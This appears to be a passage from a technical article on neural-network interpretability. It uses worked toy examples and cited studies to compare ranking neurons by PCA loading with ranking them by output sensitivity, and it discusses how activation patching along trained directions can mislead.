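Let gⱼ be the gradient of the output y with respect to neuron j, or the neuron's sensitivity. If y depends linearly on the activations, replacing neuron j's activation with its mean lowers the output by

gⱼ(hⱼ − h̄ⱼ) = gⱼ(z₁aⱼ₁ + z₂aⱼ₂ + …).

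The neuron's effect through direction k is thus the product of the score, the loading and the sensitivity. PCA provides the score and the loading. The sensitivity depends on everything that comes after the neuron, and PCA doesn't use that information. Clamping the score zₖ to zero lowers the output by

zₖ(a₁ₖg₁ + a₂ₖg₂ + …),

so a direction with large variance has little influence if its high-loading neurons have low sensitivities, or if their effects cancel.

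For example, suppose s and t are independent signals with variance one, and three neurons have activations h₁ = 4s, h₂ = 3s and h₃ = t. The output is y = h₂ + 5h₃, so changing neuron 1 does not affect the output. The first principal direction is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the second is (0, 0, 1).

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading on direction 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Loading on direction 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
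| Share of activation variance | 62% | 35% | 4% |
| Sensitivity of the output | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Share of output variance | 0% | 26% | 74% |

Ranking the neurons by variance gives the reverse of ranking them by influence on the output. Clamping the first direction, which has 96 per cent of the activation variance, removes 26 per cent of the output's variance, while clamping the second removes the other 74 per cent.

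Ranking neurons by loading would work if the output were about equally sensitive to each of them. If it isn't, an analyst interpreting a particular direction can multiply each loading by the output's sensitivity to that neuron. This product is attribution limited to one direction, so rescaling a neuron doesn't change it. In a recurrent network, a neuron can also affect the output through many later timesteps, so the sensitivity has to include those effects and can't be calculated from the neuron's outgoing weights alone.

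### Structure that the network doesn't use

A layer's activations depend on the data as well as on the network. The Apollo Research post *activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes features of the activations, which help describe their statistical structure, from features of the model, which its computations use. Suppose a network receives two numbers that always lie on a complicated curve, but treats them as unrelated. An analyst could find the curve in the activations and think it important, although no later computation uses it.

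Another example in the post is a layer of ten ReLU neurons that approximates x². The output matrix uses only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space, and nothing in the activations distinguishes that direction from the others.

The same thing happens in a smaller network that computes x² exactly for x = 0, 1, 2 and 3:

y = ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 2).

If the four inputs are equally common, the results are as follows.

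| Neuron | Loading on direction 1 | Outgoing weight | Mean squared change in y after mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | 0.78 | 1 | 1.25 |
| ReLU(x − 1) | 0.57 | 2 | 2.75 |
| ReLU(x − 2) | 0.26 | 2 | 0.75 |

The first direction explains 95 per cent of the variance, but changing the neuron with the largest loading doesn't have the largest effect. The score on this direction also isn't the square of the input. As x goes from 0 to 3 in steps of 1, the score rises by 0.78, 1.35 and 1.61, while x² rises by 1, 3 and 5.

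A reader of *activation space interpretability may be doomed* tried the ten-neuron version and found two dominant principal components. This happens because, without bias terms, every positive input gives a multiple of one activation vector and every negative input gives a multiple of another, so the activations lie in a plane. The same reader pointed out that PCA on the gradients, rather than the activations, recovers the direction that the output depends on.

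Other readers objected that researchers can check a candidate feature by changing it and watching the output. One reply was that this gives some evidence about whether a feature is causal, but is not ambitious enough for finding the features a model really uses. The objection is stronger if the aim is only to learn whether particular neurons affect a particular behaviour, since an intervention can show this without a complete list of features. The post also accepts that its argument is not decisive, which is why its title includes "may".

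### When patching a direction misleads

Interventions can mislead too, especially along directions that mix several neurons. Activation patching runs a network on one input but replaces some of its activations with those from another input. If the output changes as it would for the other input, researchers often conclude that the replaced part carries the difference. Makelov, Lange and colleagues, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), built a network of three neurons for which this conclusion is wrong. An input x produces the activations (x, 0, x), and the output is

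y = 2h₂ + h₃ = x.

Neuron 1 varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. Neuron 2 could affect the output, but it is always zero. Only neuron 3 passes the input on. PCA gives the single direction (0.71, 0, 0.71), so neurons 1 and 3 have equal loadings.

Patching the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) from input 3 into input 1 changes the output without changing neuron 3. The activations on the two inputs are (3, 0, 3) and (1, 0, 1), so their scores on this direction are 2.12 and 0.71, a difference of 1.41. Adding 1.41 times the direction to (1, 0, 1) gives (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as for input 3. The patch uses the difference in neuron 1 between the two inputs to activate neuron 2, which never happens when the network runs normally.

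Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. If Mary and John go shopping and John hands some milk to someone, the right answer is Mary. To make the model prefer the wrong name, the researchers used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it produces a chosen output. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100 per cent means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

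| What they patched | MLP hidden layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction, minus the part that later layers can't read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that point | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that the layer's output matrix maps to zero, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. A successful patch along a trained direction is therefore weak evidence that the layer normally performs the task.

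Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the practical cases to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues raise a related objection to the toy network in the 2023 version of their own paper. Its hidden layer is linear, so unlike an ordinary MLP, it can be rotated into an equivalent network where the misleading direction becomes the neuron that passes on the input.

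A newer analysis, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explains how patching part of a state can have more effect than patching all of it. Let Δ be the difference between the activations on the two inputs. To first order, patching along a unit vector d changes the output by

(dᵀΔ)(dᵀg).

The sum of these effects over a full set of perpendicular directions is gᵀΔ, the effect of patching everything. One direction's effect can therefore exceed the total only if the other directions together move the output the opposite way. In the three-neuron network, where Δ = (2, 0, 2) and g = (0, 2, 1), the effects sum to exactly gᵀΔ = 2.

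| Patched direction | Difference along it | Sensitivity along it | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.71, 0.71, 0) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 |
| (0.71, −0.71, 0) | 1.41 | −1.41 | −2 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| All three | | | 2 |

The misleading direction has an effect only because the patch leaves out a second direction that would have cancelled that effect. Patching each neuron separately gives effects of 0, 0 and 2, which correctly identifies neuron 3.

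Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that training often selects directions of this kind because common objectives keep rewarding a larger effect. In the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained this way at the last state before the output changed the answer three times as much as replacing the entire input did. Training the directions to match the effect of replacing the input removed most of the excess across fourteen models. They recommend patching the whole state as a reference because it requires no training.

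A direction chosen for its effect can thus have large entries on neurons that play no part in the computation, just as one chosen for its variance can. Setting whole neurons to values they take on other inputs avoids this problem, although changing several at once can still create combinations of values that never occur normally.

### Small sets of neurons that are enough

Several studies of larger networks have used interventions to find small groups of neurons that are enough for a task. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* compares how many neurons, and how many directions learned by sparse autoencoders, it takes to reproduce a behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B. Many researchers prefer the learned directions because they expect a concept to be spread over too many neurons to study one at a time.

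The behaviour is subject–verb agreement, in four kinds of sentence. The simplest begins "The parents" and needs "are" instead of "is". Harder ones put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The researchers ranked units by attribution on 300 pairs of sentences for each kind and tested the highest-ranked ones on 40 new pairs. Their measure m is the score of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. They kept a group of units C, replaced all the others of the same type with their means, and calculated

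faithfulness = (m(C) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none)),

where m(all) comes from the intact model and m(none) from replacing every unit. If the intact model scores 4, replacing everything gives 0 and the group alone gives 3.6, the faithfulness is 0.9. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula after replacing the group and keeping everything else. A perfect group has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

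About 200 MLP neurons, counting a neuron separately at each token position, came close to both ideals. It took roughly as many autoencoder directions to do the same. This result depended on the ranking method. With integrated gradients, it took somewhat more neurons than autoencoder directions. The gap closed when the researchers switched to RelP, which replaces each nonlinear step with a linear approximation for the given input before computing gradients.

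The study also offers evidence that the neuron axes are special. Reproducing the behaviour took about 100 times as many MLP output coordinates as neurons, even though only one matrix multiplication separates the hidden activations from the output. One would expect this difference if the activation function makes the neuron axes useful.

The groups can also have recognisable roles. Attribution selected 257 neurons on a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers picked 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted their labels. Scaling the group labelled "state" did not change the top answer, so a plausible description did not always match a group's effect.

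*Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) reports similar sparsity in protein models. Proteins often contain a sequence of amino acids that appears twice, sometimes with small changes. The researchers hid one amino acid in one copy and had the model ESM-3 predict it. They identified the attention heads and MLPs that mattered for this task, then kept only the highest-ranked neurons in each of those MLPs. Keeping about 3 per cent of the neurons per layer recovered almost all of the model's performance. Some of these neurons respond to groups of biochemically similar amino acids, which is useful when one copy has mutated.

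Researchers add steering vectors to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) could remove 85 to 96 per cent of the coordinates of steering vectors in the residual stream and keep most of the effect.

Addition requires a somewhat larger group of neurons. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, adds two numbers from 0 to 99. They used attribution to estimate each MLP neuron's effect, kept the top 1 per cent, or 4,587 neurons, and replaced the rest with their means. The model still completed 80 per cent of the prompts. The inputs to many of these neurons rise and fall regularly with the numbers, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100.

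The studies of agreement, proteins and addition all ranked neurons by estimated effect, so they are evidence for using neurons as units of analysis but not for choosing them by loading. None of them kept an equally large group of the highest-loading neurons for comparison. Adding this test would be easy and would show how much performance an analyst loses by choosing neurons by loading instead of estimated effect.

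Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whole principal directions in the residual stream at the position of the first number. They patched in either the full state, its first nine principal components, or a fitted nine-term curve that combines a straight line with circles of the four periods above. The table shows the largest increase in the score of the correct answer at any layer.

| Task | Full state | Nine principal components | Fitted curve |
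|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |

The principal components restored 73 to 96 per cent of the full effect on these tasks, and they did better than the fitted curve on division and multiplication. Directions with high variance can therefore carry much of what a network uses, as the first two components did in the recurrent network. For addition and subtraction, though, a description based on how the numbers repeat worked better than one based on variance with the same number of terms.
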